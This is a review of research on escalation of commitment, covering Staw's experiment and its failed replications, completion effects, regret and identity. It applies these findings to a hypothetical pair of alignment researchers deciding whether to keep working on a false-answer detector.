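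The new investment can relieve the discomfort even if it eventually fails, because it postpones the admission. For the false-answer detector, continuing is worth 40p and switching is worth 12 if we ignore feelings, so the threshold is 0.30. Suppose that admitting the detector was a mistake would feel as bad to the two researchers as losing 8 units. If they stop, they get 12 − 8, or 4. If they continue, they have to make the admission only if the detector fails, so continuing is worth 40p − 8(1 − p). This exceeds 4 when p is above 0.25, so the threshold falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

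But the prospect of embarrassment in a year may trouble them only half as much as embarrassment now. Continuing is then worth 40p − 4(1 − p), and the threshold drops to 0.18. If making the admission now felt as bad as losing 24 units, and the prospect of making it in a year felt half as bad, they would continue however small the chance of success.

People who did not make the first choice, or whose choice turned out well, have no mistake to admit. The theory therefore predicts that commitment will be highest among people who made the choice themselves and then got bad news. This is a statistical interaction, because the effect of responsibility depends on the results.

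### Staw's experiment

Barry Staw reported this interaction in 1976. He asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to make financial decisions for an imaginary company with two divisions, consumer products and industrial products. All of the company's $10 million in extra research money had to go to one division. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) obtained the case from Staw and reprinted its figures in *Escalation Bias*. Over ten years both divisions had gone from earning about $15 million a year to losing a little money, so neither was clearly the better investment.

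About half of the students made this choice themselves, and the rest read that another financial officer had made it. The story then moved ahead five years. Some students learned that the chosen division had returned to profit while the other's losses had grown, and some learned the opposite. All the students then divided another $20 million between the divisions however they liked. Staw measured how much went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

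Students who had made the choice gave that division 64.8% of the money (about $13.0 million) after bad news and 46.0% ($9.2 million) after good news. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, quote Staw's test statistics, which imply that students who had not made the choice gave it roughly $9.4 million after bad news and $8.4 million after good news. Responsibility therefore added about $3.5 million after bad news but only $0.8 million after good news, as the theory predicts.

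The experiment does not show that any of these students decided badly. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the case contained too little information to work out which division would earn more from the money. A student might reasonably have thought the struggling division needed research more, or split the money because the future was uncertain. The evidence for self-justification is the difference between the groups, so the theory depends heavily on whether other researchers can replicate it.

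### The replications

Some early attempts to replicate Staw's finding failed. Armstrong and colleagues describe a 1985 study by Singer and Singer, who repeated only the condition in which Staw had found the strongest effect. Their 96 participants put 46% of the money back into the failing division, compared with 64.8% in Staw's study.

Armstrong and colleagues then ran seven comparisons with 365 business students in the United States and New Zealand. Every student made the first choice, and the money went to advertising or product design instead of research. Averaged over the seven comparisons, students reinvested 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. They invested more after bad results in only two comparisons, and neither difference was statistically significant.

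A defender of Staw could reply that research takes longer than advertising to pay off, so his students had better reason to be patient. Armstrong and colleagues tested this by telling some students that the new figures covered five quarters instead of five years. If patience was the explanation, the shorter period should have led people to stay with a struggling division more often. Across three such tests, the average effect was close to zero.

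A Polish-language replication, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021), also failed. It tested a different 365 people and found no escalation. Participants invested more in the more promising projects. Neither skill with numbers nor the habit of checking one's first intuition predicted who would escalate. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, FORRT's entry for Staw's paper in an online atlas of replications, also lists a 2022 attempt by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt with a mixed outcome.

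Dhanda and colleagues suggest that translating the materials into Polish might explain the 2021 failure. Their own replication avoids that problem. They gave the case to 400 Americans online, kept the wording and figures identical or close to Staw's, and registered their plan in advance. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how much of the $20 million each group gave on average to the division chosen first.

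| Who made the first choice, and how it turned out | Staw, 1976 | Dhanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, badly | 13.0 | 8.41 |
| The participant, well | 9.2 | 11.49 |
| Somebody else, badly | about 9.4 | 6.99 |
| Somebody else, well | about 8.4 | 9.02 |

Overall, participants who had made the first choice gave their division 0.41 standard deviations more money than the others did. This matches the original study, but the effect of results was the opposite. Bad news made people give less, whether or not they had made the first choice. Those who had chosen the failing division did not escalate their commitment, giving it 42% of the new money and the rest to the other division.

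The interaction was missing as well. Responsibility added $1.42 million after bad results and $2.47 million after good ones. The difference could easily be chance, but its direction is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The interaction Staw reported is just outside the range of sizes that fit the new data.

### What is left of the theory

In the 2025 data, people invested more in an option they had chosen themselves, as the theory predicts. But the data do not support the part of the theory that explained escalation, because bad news did not lead people to invest more, and responsibility did not have a larger effect after bad news than after good news.

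Dhanda and colleagues nonetheless count their result as support for self-justification, which overstates the evidence. Responsibility seemed to make the most difference to people whose divisions had returned to profit, and they had nothing to justify. Something else must explain at least part of their commitment.

People who made the first choice may reinvest more in their division because they preferred it all along. People who choose freely will mostly choose what they think is best, while people who inherit a decision will often think the other option was better. A year later, the first group will still tend to think more highly of the project. According to *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, an earlier pair of studies found that this preference accounted for the entire effect of responsibility. But the 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues found that preference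 had only a small effect, too small to explain all of the effect of responsibility.

*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* tried to separate the two explanations using real money. In its second experiment, 49 people each played 150 rounds of a simplified poker game against a computer. They started each round with 150 points and could see both players' cards and three shared ones. Paying 50 points revealed a fourth shared card. They could then stop and keep the remaining 100 points, or pay them to play to the end and receive 300 points if they won. Ignoring ties, playing on was worthwhile whenever the chance of losing was below two-thirds.

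In a third of the rounds, the player made the first payment. In another third, a computer adviser made it at random, and in the rest, a second adviser made it only when the odds were good. Players knew which adviser was which. Before the game, they had also said whether they would invest in each starting position, so the researchers could account for their preferences.

At the same odds and with the same stated preference, players were more likely to continue rounds they had started themselves than rounds started by the good adviser. Another experiment, with 80 people online, also found that responsibility increased persistence. These results are better evidence for an effect of ownership than any version of Staw's case. However, players stated their preference only as a yes or no, which doesn't show how much they liked a hand, and they may have been especially keen on the hands they chose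 to play.

The players also made the opposite mistake, often giving up hands that were worth continuing, even very good ones. Responsibility for the first choice made them less likely to do this, but more likely to continue with bad hands. It seems to have pushed them towards continuing whatever the odds, which helped them when the hand was worth continuing and hurt them when it wasn't.

The evidence against self-justification is not conclusive. The real-money investment study by Negrini and colleagues found no effect of responsibility, but its participants knew neither the cost of the first investment nor its chance of success when they made it. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* suggests that this uncertainty may have prevented an effect. People who could not have known better have little to reproach themselves for, so the theory would not predict much self-justification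 in that study.

*Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) tested 257 undergraduates and reported that bad results and responsibility for them contributed to escalation but were not necessary for it.

### Goals that people set themselves

People can feel responsible for a goal as well as a decision. Lee, Keil and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment*, tested this with 99 American undergraduates matched in groups of three. The first student in each group set a goal for what percentage of the letter a's in a short text to circle within a minute. The average goal was 74%. The second student was assigned the same goal and also worked on it. The third did no circling, but learned that a predecessor had set the goal and missed it.

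The students then planned how to divide two more minutes. They could keep circling a's, with earlier progress counting towards the original goal, or set a new goal for the letter i. They earned ten cents for each percentage point in a goal they reached and nothing for a goal they missed. Students who had set the original goal planned to spend 71% of the time on it, compared with 60% for those who had been working on an assigned goal and 51% for those who inherited it. Only the difference between setting and inheriting a goal was statistically significant.

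Circling a's was probably not a failing course of action. Someone who aimed for 74% and found 50% in the first minute would need about half a minute more at the same pace. Continuing could be the best choice under the forward-looking rule, and if so, the students who set their own goals may have planned better than the others.

It is also unclear whether inheriting the goal made participants more objective. The answers in the group that inherited it were much closer together, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, compared with 29 and 33 in the other two groups. This narrow spread and the average of 51% suggest that many of them split the time roughly in half. They had never tried the task and had little else to go on. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that experience with the task differed between the groups.

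Their second experiment used a longer text and asked 109 students how willing they were to continue. Average willingness was 85 out of 100 for students who set the goal, 76 for those working on somebody else's and 66 for those who inherited it. This time the researchers also measured how responsible students felt for reaching the goal, and it made no significant difference to their willingness. Lee and colleagues conclude that people persisted because they wanted to reach a goal they had set, not to justify themselves.

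The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is thin. The researchers asked two short questions about responsibility after the decision, and a student can feel responsible for circling letters without feeling that her competence is in doubt. Still, the result fits the replications of Staw, where being responsible for a choice increased commitment but self-justification was not clearly the reason. It might also help explain why companies sometimes abandon failing projects by replacing the manager.

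### Regret about stopping and regret about continuing

Someone may also persist because of how she expects to feel later. If she stops and the same idea succeeds elsewhere, she will regret stopping, which researchers call drop regret. If she continues and the project fails, she will regret continuing, which they call keep regret.

In 2007 Wong and Kwong reported that people escalated more when they would find out what they had missed by withdrawing. Dhanda and colleagues tried to replicate this with 568 people, who imagined having $10 at stake on whether a bus would arrive soon. The scenarios varied whether people had made the bet themselves or taken it over from a friend, and whether they would learn the outcome if they withdrew. The replication found no effect of responsibility or of finding out, though both effects had been medium to large in the original study.

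The answers about regret suggest one reason responsibility might have made so little difference. Among people who would learn the outcome whether or not they withdrew, those who had made the bet themselves expected more regret than the others if they withdrew and the bus came (5.5 compared with 4.7, on a scale up to 10). But they also expected more regret if they stayed in and lost (7.3 compared with 6.1). The first kind of regret is a reason to stay in and the second is a reason to withdraw, so an increase in both need not change anyone's decision.

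The same paper reports a failed replication of a 1996 experiment on regret and gambling. In the original, people's choice between a risky gamble and a safe one depended on which results they expected to see afterwards. The replication did not find this effect among 441 new participants, 79% of whom took the safe gamble. The replications differ from the originals in some ways, including that the participants were American online workers instead of students in Hong Kong and Amsterdam. But a motive that disappears when the participants change would be a poor general explanation of escalation.

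In *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) studied how a mistake on one project affects a decision about the next among people who decide on projects for a living. In their first experiment, 126 innovation managers imagined working for a company that makes car sensors. In the scenario, they had already supported an airbag sensor through two reviews, at a cost of €15.68 million. Launching it would cost another €3 million, and the sensor would miss all the company's targets. For example, it would earn €250,000 a year, when the company required €500,000. At that rate it would take 12 years to recover the cost of the launch, so stopping looks right.

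Before deciding whether to fund an airbag sensor, each manager read about an earlier mistake on a brake sensor project. Half read that they had supported a launch that failed. The other half read that they had advised against a launch and then watched a competitor succeed with a similar product. Managers who had wrongly stopped the brake sensor were more willing to fund the airbag sensor than those who had wrongly continued, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale. Together with attitudes to risk and knowledge of the industry, the type of past mistake explained about 5% of the variation in their answers.

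This experiment had no group without a past mistake, so it cannot show whether wrongly stopping made people bolder, wrongly continuing made them more cautious, or both. In a 2008 paper by Ku, which Nickel and colleagues cite, people who regretted an earlier escalation escalated less on a later task, so at least some of the difference may come from greater caution.

Their second experiment, with 176 managers, let participants make the first mistake themselves. This is more realistic, but the managers who wrongly continued may have differed from the start from those who wrongly stopped. Wrongly continuing increased keep regret and reduced later escalation among managers who were not much concerned with security and avoiding losses. Wrongly stopping increased drop regret and later escalation among those strongly motivated by gains and ideals. Because these effects appeared only in some subgroups,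 they need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

A past mistake can also be evidence. Suppose the detector researchers once abandoned a different method when its scores stalled at about 75%, and another team then got it to 92%. They would have learned that such a plateau may not be final, and could reasonably raise the detector's odds. If they had abandoned it because a grant ran out, the other team's success would hurt just as much but be much weaker evidence about the detector. The detector's odds are so close to the threshold that even a small increase would change the decision.

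### When the project is part of who someone is

A manager may be responsible for how a company divided $20 million without seeing that decision as part of her identity. In 1986 Joel Brockner and colleagues published a study of escalation when feedback has negative implications for a person's identity. Management scholars cite it to support the idea that people who want to think well of themselves respond to such feedback by investing more, hoping to show that they were right. On this view, someone who takes a failure as a judgement on her ability should persist more than someone who puts the same failure down to bad luck.

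Self-justification theory would lose its best-known evidence if its defenders argued that the replications failed because the case was too trivial to threaten anyone's ego. Nobody's self-image depends on an imaginary consumer products division, so the participants may have had nothing to protect. But Staw's students had no more at stake than the people who repeated his experiment, so his original result would also need another explanation.

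Ego threat ranked high in the 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, but that analysis predates the large replications. Identity seems to be a plausible cause of escalation with weaker support than its reputation suggests. The card game and the letter-circling task provide better support for the effect of owning a decision or a goal, but both are very different from owning an idea that one has defended for years.

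### The person behind an agenda

Applying these findings to AI alignment is extrapolation, because the participants were students, online workers and innovation managers, and most of them had been responsible for their choice for less than an hour. But if identity matters, there are reasons to expect it to matter more in research.

Researchers often choose their own problems. Someone who proposes a research agenda, meaning a connected set of projects that rest on one approach, may spend years explaining it, recruiting people to it and introducing herself as the person who works on it. Being known for an agenda also affects jobs and funding, which gives her a practical reason to continue even if her self-image is secure. The wish to protect her self-image is a separate motive, which she could feel even if nobody were watching.

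A single result can also seem to be about several things at once. Suppose one of the two detector researchers has argued for five years that the numbers inside a language model can be used to tell whether its answers are true. A best score of 73.5% after 18 designs could mean that these designs were poor, that the whole approach cannot reach 90%, or that she is bad at choosing approaches. The score is strong evidence for the first, weaker evidence for the second and almost no evidence for the third. But if she takes it as a judgment of her ability to choose approaches, she has a motive to explain away the evidence for the other two.

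A researcher can more easily believe what she would like to believe when success has no agreed measure. Unlike the detector, an agenda that aims to understand how models represent truth has no target number. A disappointing result can therefore always count as progress in understanding, and sometimes that will be correct. Bowen argued from equivocal feedback of this kind that many supposed cases of escalation are honest dilemmas.

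Attachment to an agenda makes researchers less willing to abandon it, which can help those who would otherwise quit too early. In the card game, responsibility reduced the number of good hands that people gave up. Suppose a cautious researcher would abandon the detector unless its odds were above 0.40, when the right threshold is 0.30. If thinking of the project as hers lowers her threshold by 0.10, she will make the right decision. The same attachment would lead someone who already had the right threshold to continue at odds as low as 0.20, with an expected loss of up to 4 units. Nobody has measured which kind of researcher is more common in alignment.

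A new project leader who inherits the detector may also be attached to an agenda of her own, one that could use the 12 person-months. Dropping the detector would not embarrass her, and may even support her view that the field has been looking in the wrong place. She could abandon it at odds of 0.35 as easily as its founder could continue it at 0.25.

Researchers might find it easier to drop a failing method if they identified with a problem instead. Someone who sees herself as working on the problem of false answers can stop trying to read a model's internal activity and keep her identity as a researcher, which is harder for someone known for that technique. This is a guess based on the theory, and it has a drawback, since a method may need a few stubborn believers to get through its early failures.

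The interaction Staw was looking for suggests a way to distinguish self-justification from ordinary enthusiasm in a real project. Before the next batch of designs, the founders and a colleague who knows the work but did not start it could each write down the probability of reaching 90%. If the founders say 0.40 and the colleague says 0.30, that proves little, because the founders may know more or may just like the idea better. The useful comparison is how far each estimate moves after bad results. If the batch fails and the colleague drops to 0.15, founders who agree with her about the strength of the evidence should drop to about 0.22. If they say 0.38 instead, they are probably resisting the evidence.

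## Projects that seem to be almost working

The completion effect is a greater willingness to continue a project because it seems nearly finished, whatever it has cost. It can give a researcher another reason to carry on after bad results. It is easy to confuse with the sunk-cost effect, because most projects near their end have also used up most of their money. The radar plane was both expensive and nearly finished. Roth and colleagues note that several researchers think the sunk-cost literature has often confused the two effects.

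### Separating nearness from money

Conlon and Garland (1993) asked people about a research and development project, and varied how complete it was separately from how much it had cost. Completion seemed to drive the decision to continue. In *Too Close to Quit*, Garland and Conlon (1998) repeated and extended this work with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. Completion again strongly influenced whether people would invest more, and the usual sunk-cost effect did not appear. *Wearing out your shoes to prevent someone else from stepping into them* (Hoelzl and Loewenstein, 2005) reports that in one of the 1998 studies, larger sunk costs made people less willing to continue.

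Garland and Conlon attribute their results to goal substitution. A company starts a project to make a profit, but as the work advances, finishing it becomes a goal in its own right and can displace the original one.

*The Effect of Goal Distance on Goal Value and Escalation of Commitment* (Ting, 2009) describes a similar test that Boehne and Paese ran in 2000. Participants read about a project that was either 10% or 90% complete and had either a low or a high sunk cost. They were willing to put more money into the project when it was 90% complete but not when it was 10% complete, and the sunk cost made no difference.

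Much of this preference may be sensible. Suppose a project has cost $9 million so far and its costs rise evenly with progress. It needs another $1 million if it is 90% complete, but another $81 million if it is only 10% complete. Anyone following the forward-looking rule would be more willing to finish it in the first case.

The same arithmetic could hide a sunk-cost effect. At 90% complete, a project that has cost $1 million needs only about $0.11 million more, while one that has cost $9 million needs $1 million. With the expensive project, people have more past spending to regret but also more left to pay, and the two effects could cancel out. An experimenter can avoid the problem by stating the remaining cost and the payoff, but Ting complains that escalation vignettes have often left this information out.

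Other studies suggest that both effects may matter. Moon (2001), in *Looking forward and looking back*, used responses from 340 participants to argue that sunk costs and the need to complete something influence decisions both separately and in combination. Researchers at the University of Idaho have tried to separate the effect of being near completion from that of time already spent. Dredge, Delgado and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Sunk Time and Project Completion on Decisions to Continue*, found no significant effect of either, though people's decisions were more closely related to nearness to completion. Billings and Thorsteinson (2023), in *Sunk Cost and Completion Effects in Progress Decisions Involving Time*, used ten scenarios and found both effects, with completion the stronger predictor.

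*Progress decisions involving time* (Thorsteinson and Billings, 2024) is the largest of these projects, with five studies and seven samples. It initially found strong evidence for completion effects and weaker evidence for sunk-time effects. Sunk time mattered more when the goal was to accomplish something, such as writing a paper for a class, than when it was to enjoy something, such as a television show. But the sunk-time effect did not appear when the researchers observed people's behaviour instead of asking about imagined choices, nor did it appear in a vignette version of the same study. The paper concludes that any effect of sunk time is small and may partly be a completion effect.

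Most of the evidence for the completion effect also comes from hypothetical scenarios, so the effect might not hold up with real stakes, just as the sunk-cost effect did not in the experiment by Negrini and colleagues.

### When people can calculate the answer

Meyer (2013), in *The critical point*, found no completion effect with a vignette that gave full financial information. The participants were 81 people who worked on projects for a South African mining company and were taking a course that covered project evaluation. They could use calculators. The imagined project was supposed to cost 350 million rand and earn a return of 25%, which implies a benefit of R437.5 million, but the latest forecast put the total cost at R450 million.

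Of the participants who read that the project was at the end of month 3 and had cost R100 million, 84% continued. Among those who read that it was at the end of month 9 and had cost R285 million, 77% did. A completion effect would have made the second figure higher, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

Meyer treats continuing as escalation because the total cost had passed the expected benefit, but under the forward-looking rule that is the wrong comparison. At month 3, finishing would cost another R350 million, and the company would give up R40 million it could get from selling equipment and material. Continuing would therefore cost R390 million, for an expected benefit of R437.5 million. At month 9, the corresponding amounts were R165 million and R100 million, for a total of R265 million. Unless the company had a much better use for the money, continuing was right both times,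 and the ten people who stopped at month 9 gave up an expected net gain of R172.5 million.

### Why the last stretch attracts effort

In 1932 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals move faster as they get closer to a goal, a pattern known as the goal gradient. Ting cites later research in which customers who were earning a reward through purchases bought more often as they got closer to it.

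Prospect theory offers one explanation, if people judge their position relative to the goal and see any shortfall as a loss. Suppose being x steps short feels as bad as −√x. Moving from ten steps short to nine then brings relief of only 0.16, while the final step brings relief of 1. Ting proposes a slightly different explanation, that people value the goal itself more as they approach it.

Ting had 186 undergraduates play 30 rounds of a game to test whether being close to success could push people past the point where they should stop. In each round, they could pay points to draw balls from a cage, without putting them back, until they found the winning one. Some players started with ten balls. The others started with 15 and drew the first five for free, so if they had not won by then, they faced the same odds and prices as the first group. The first seven paid draws were worth at least their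 price on average, but the last three were not.

Players who had already made five free draws paid for an average of 5.32 more before giving up or emptying the cage, compared with 4.75 for the others. They were also more likely to continue past the seventh. They had made more progress through the cage, but the remaining choice was the same. Ting notes another possible explanation, that the free draws let them win more often, so they had more points to play with.

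Players in the game went beyond the sensible part of the completion effect, but they lost little by doing so. The last three draws returned on average 98%, 96% and 94% of the points spent on them, and the points could not buy anything. Some players may have thought that finding the ball was worth a small loss. Both groups also stopped too early on average, before the seventh draw, and being closer to the end partly corrected this. Hoelzl and Loewenstein cite a 2004 study by Zikmund-Fisher in which most participants also quit too early on a task with repeated decisions.

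Players who faced higher prices stopped sooner, and Ting takes this as evidence that higher sunk costs reduce escalation. But higher prices also made most of the remaining draws worse value, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of past spending.

Ting's other experiments used real prizes. In one, 151 undergraduates solved word puzzles to win a coffee mug. Halfway through, some needed about 10 more answers and others needed about 20. The group closer to winning then worked for 17.5 minutes and the other group for 13.4, adjusted for earlier performance. But the closer group had good reason to keep trying, since 66% of them won the mug, compared with 32% of the other group. Ting acknowledges that the results cannot show whether the extra time was irrational.

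In a third experiment, 119 students worked on puzzles to win a large chocolate bar, and would get a small one if they failed. The puzzles included two strings of letters that had no solution, though the students had no way of knowing this. Being closer to winning made students spend about 23 seconds longer on these two strings (1.72 minutes, compared with 1.33 minutes for the other students).

Before they continued, the students also named the prices at which they would sell each bar. Those closer to winning asked slightly more for the large bar ($2.33 against $2.25) and slightly less for the small one ($1.28 against $1.40). Ting concludes that people approaching a goal start to undervalue the alternatives. But neither difference was significant by itself, and in a follow-up with 36 people, the closer group valued the small bar slightly more than the other group.

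If Ting is right, the two detector researchers might undervalue the other project, and so continue at lower odds than they should.

Goal substitution would affect them differently. Suppose they want to finish their list of 30 designs for its own sake, and finishing it would be worth 4 units to them even if every design failed. They would continue whenever 40p + 4 was greater than 12, which means whenever p was above 0.20. With six months of work left, the threshold would be 0.05, and with less than four months left, they would finish however poor the odds.

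Continuing a hopeless project wastes less time when the project is close to its end. But if it always seems to have three months left, people can waste years on it.

### How a project can look closer than it is

Companies usually know what fraction of a building or an aircraft they have finished. The detector's researchers do not, and their scores are easy to misread. If their first design scored 51% and their best has scored 73.5%, they have gained 22.5 of the 39 points they needed to reach 90%, or 58%. Dividing 73.5 by 90 gives 82%, which makes the project seem closer to its goal.

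Suppose their best score rose from 51% to 63%, 69%, 72% and then 73.5% over the 18 designs. The gains were 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 points, each half the size of the one before. If the pattern holds, the next gains will be 0.75, 0.375 and so on. All future gains will total 1.5 points, so the score will approach 75% and never reach 90%. The average gain of about 5.6 points is misleading because it suggests that three more improvements would take them past 90%.

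The pair need another 16.5 points to get there. If each gain is still a fixed fraction of the one before, that fraction would have to be more than eleven-twelfths instead of a half.

The five scores don't support the forecast of three more steps. They are too few to prove that the gains will keep halving, and a new idea could start another run of improvement. But the best score so far can never fall, so it will seem to show progress even if the pair are trying designs at random.

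Through luck, a design's best score can be well above its usual performance. Suppose the pair train the same design repeatedly, changing only the random numbers it starts from, and the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 runs will on average be 1.87 standard deviations, or about 3.7 points, above the design's true average. A design that averages 69.8% could easily reach a best score of 73.5% in 20 runs.

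The best of five runs would be only about 2.3 points above average. Going from five runs to 20 would by itself raise the pair's best score by about 1.4 points, nearly all of the last improvement from 72% to 73.5%. No realistic number of runs would raise a 70% detector to 90% by luck, but extra runs can make a stalled project appear to be making progress. The pair can check for this by running the winning design several more times on new questions and reporting the average.

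### Explaining failures away

Ambiguous results are easy to read hopefully, most easily by assuming that some detail went wrong. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that her approach is sound. A proper test of a sound approach succeeds 60% of the time, and an unsound approach always fails. After one failed test she should lower her estimate to 29%, and after three, to 6%.

Now suppose she thinks each test had an even chance of being worthless because of a bug or bad data. She should still learn from the failures, but more slowly, with her estimate falling to 41% after one and 26% after three. If she is certain each time that a problem like this caused the failure, her estimate will stay at 50% however many tests fail.

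Blaming the details is often reasonable. In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded how scientists in leading molecular biology laboratories reasoned about new data in their meetings. More than half of their findings were unexpected. The scientists usually suspected the method first, and began to look for a new explanation when the surprising result kept coming back. This order is sensible because experiments do go wrong, and a contaminated sample is not a good reason to abandon a theory. But it only works if researchers then fix the suspected fault and repeat the experiment.

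It also matters which results the pair check. A bug can raise a score as well as lower it, for instance if some of the test questions are in the detector's training data. If the pair look for bugs only after disappointing scores, they will leave in the bugs that inflate their results.

People may also be less open about problems when they think they are nearly finished. *The Consequences of Completion* (Jensen, Conlon and colleagues, 2011) reports three studies, one of them on groups, that linked a high level of completion with willingness to conceal negative information about a project. A funder who relies on the team's own reports could therefore hear the least about problems just when the team is asking for a final extension.

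Slot machines often come up in discussions of nearness, but research on them adds little evidence that seeming close to success makes people persist. A near miss is a losing result that resembles a win, such as two matching symbols with the third just out of line. Psychologists have long suggested that near misses keep gamblers playing, but experimenters have had trouble reproducing this effect on how long people play.

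### Whether repeated failures lead to success

In some tasks, each failure improves the odds of the next attempt. In a study of 84 pairs of people, Hoelzl and Loewenstein used a cage that started with 99 brown marbles and one red one. The first player in each pair had $5, paid ten cents a draw and would win $7 for drawing the red marble. Drawn marbles stayed out of the cage. After 20 practice draws, a player willing to make up to 50 more would finish with $5.91 on average, compared with $5 for stopping immediately.

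Players continued for longer if they would find out what they had missed by stopping, or if the second player could take over where they left off. Researchers who think they are close may similarly dislike the idea of another team finishing their work. In this game, both influences pushed people towards the choice with the better average result.

The detector's 30 candidate designs may not include one that works. The 18 failures have lowered the project's overall chance of success to 29% but raised each remaining design's chance from 1.7% to 2.4%. People who think only about the next attempt will feel that they are getting closer.

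Researchers can also learn from their attempts, which players drawing marbles cannot. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, looked at whether people who keep failing tend to improve until they succeed. They used three very large sets of records:

| Attempts | Size of the data | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health, 1985–2015 | 776,721 applications by 139,091 scientists | Getting the grant |
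| Start-ups with venture capital, 1970–2016 | 58,111 companies involving 253,579 people | A stock market listing or high-value sale within five years of the first such investment |
| Terrorist attacks, 1970–2017 | 170,350 attacks by 3,178 organisations | Killing at least one person |

Among those who eventually succeeded, the last failure was generally better than the first, though the evidence for start-ups was weaker. Later attempts would not have improved if success were a matter of luck. Long runs of failures were also more common than luck alone would produce, whereas steady learning by everyone would have made them rarer.

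Yin and colleagues built a model to explain both findings. Each attempt has many components, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application, and each component has a quality between 0 and 1. For every component, a person either reuses the best version from her last k attempts or makes a new one of random quality. If the best version has quality x, she makes a new one with probability (1 − x)^α, so she is less likely to replace a good component. The parameter α controls how much higher quality reduces the chance that she replaces a component.

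With α = 0.6, she replaces a component of quality 0.9 about a quarter of the time. The new version will probably be worse, and she can go back to the good one only if she can draw on her last two attempts (k = 2) rather than just the last (k = 1). The model has a threshold at k = 1/α, which here is about 1.7. People below it keep discarding good work and the quality of their work soon stops improving, while people above it keep getting better and finish each new attempt faster because they can reuse more of the old ones. Two people who differ only slightly in how much they draw on past attempts can therefore end up with very different results.

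According to the model, the time between attempts should indicate which group someone is in. In all three data sets, the gaps between failures became shorter for those who eventually succeeded and showed no clear trend for those who did not. The two groups already differed by the second gap, even though their first attempts had been about equally good and they had failed about the same number of times in a row. If one picked a grant applicant from each group, the timing of their first three failures would identify the eventually successful one nearly 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

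The unsuccessful group were people and organisations that had not tried again for at least five years. Some might have succeeded if they had, so the study cannot show whether they were right to stop. Faster attempts may also reflect other things, such as having more staff or caring more about the goal. The pattern remained when Yin and colleagues excluded revised applications, which suggests that it was not merely due to applicants who needed to make only small revisions.

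Based on these results, the detector's researchers can learn more from how long each design took than from the number of failures. If they were reusing the best parts of earlier designs, later designs should have been quicker to build. Each of the 18 took a month, so they may have been starting again each time. This is weak evidence, because designing a detector is not much like applying for a grant.

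Getting faster would not have been enough for the model to apply, because it also assumes that every component can be improved until it is nearly perfect. A method that cannot get past 75% breaks that assumption. Its developers could learn from every failure, work faster each time and still never reach 90%.

### The case for one more try

Defenders of a stalled project can reply that many successful projects looked the same shortly before they worked. Yin and colleagues mention Thomas Edison, who famously failed more than a thousand times before he found the right filament for the light bulb. Their data partly support this reply, since people who eventually succeeded had failed as many times in a row as people who did not. A long run of failures is therefore a poor reason to stop on its own.

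However, the reply is based only on projects that worked. Suppose that 20 out of 100 projects eventually succeed, and that 16 of those 20 stall along the way, as do 60 of the 80 failures. Most successful projects would then have looked stuck at some point, but only 16 of the 76 stalled projects, or 21%, would succeed. If the detector's chance of success were 21%, the pair should stop if they had 12 months of work left and continue if they had six.

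They can do better than rely on an average if they know why the detector is failing. It misses 26.5 of every 100 false answers. Suppose 18 of those are long answers that it misses because the code cuts them off before the false part. Fixing this could raise the score to as much as 91.5%, and the pair might be able to test the fix in a week. In that case they are close, and an outsider who saw only the flattening scores would be wrong to tell them to stop. If instead the misses are spread across every kind of question, and nobody can say what the next 12 designs have that the first 18 lacked, they have little reason to expect a sudden jump.

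## Colleagues, careers and the price of changing direction

A researcher who thinks her project should end still has to tell her colleagues, her funder and perhaps her next employer. If they would think less of her for stopping, continuing may be her best choice, even if she has judged the odds correctly and has no attachment to the work. The forward-looking rule can therefore lead to different answers depending on whether she counts the benefits to herself or to her field.

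### Past success and approving colleagues

Most escalation experiments use students or online workers. Domurath, Behrens and Patzelt (2015), in *Scientists' commitment to underperforming research projects*, instead collected 3,072 judgements from 96 scientists. They used conjoint analysis, in which each person judges a series of short scenarios that differ in several features, and a statistical model estimates how much weight people gave each feature.

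Past success made the scientists more willing to keep investing in underperforming projects. This effect was stronger when their professional network was larger, when their ties to it were closer and when its feedback was mostly positive. In an invented example, a record of success might raise willingness to continue from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale for a scientist with a few distant contacts, and from 4 to 6 for one with many close contacts.

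The effect of communication is less clear. Domurath et al. expected frequent contact with colleagues to strengthen the influence of past success, but the contact weakened that influence. An earlier study with the same kind of design, *Networks and the decision to persist with underperforming R&D projects* (2011), analysed 1,632 decisions by 51 scientists responsible for research projects. Approving feedback made them more persistent, especially if they communicated often with their network. Perhaps frequent contact amplifies whatever colleagues think, including their doubts, but neither study tested this.

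Each scientist made many comparisons, so a person's general optimism is less likely to distort the results. But the projects were imaginary, and a scenario that spells out what colleagues think may give their opinion more weight than it would have in a busy laboratory. An underperforming project may also still succeed, so these results cannot show how many of the decisions to continue were mistakes.

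Researchers can reasonably give some weight to past success. Suppose the false-answer detector's researchers had a record that justified starting at 60% instead of 50%. After 18 failures, they would have been at 37.5%, which is high enough to continue, instead of 29%.

People may give too much weight to their past successes. *Escalation of Commitment in the Life Sciences* (Krastev, 2023) reports an online experiment with 427 professionals in pharmacology and biotechnology. Those who had brought drugs to market were overconfident about doing it again, which led them to escalate their commitment to a failing project. *Sunk-Cost Bias and Knowing When to Terminate a Research Project* (2022) argues that the optimism scientists need to get through setbacks also makes them continue when success is unlikely.

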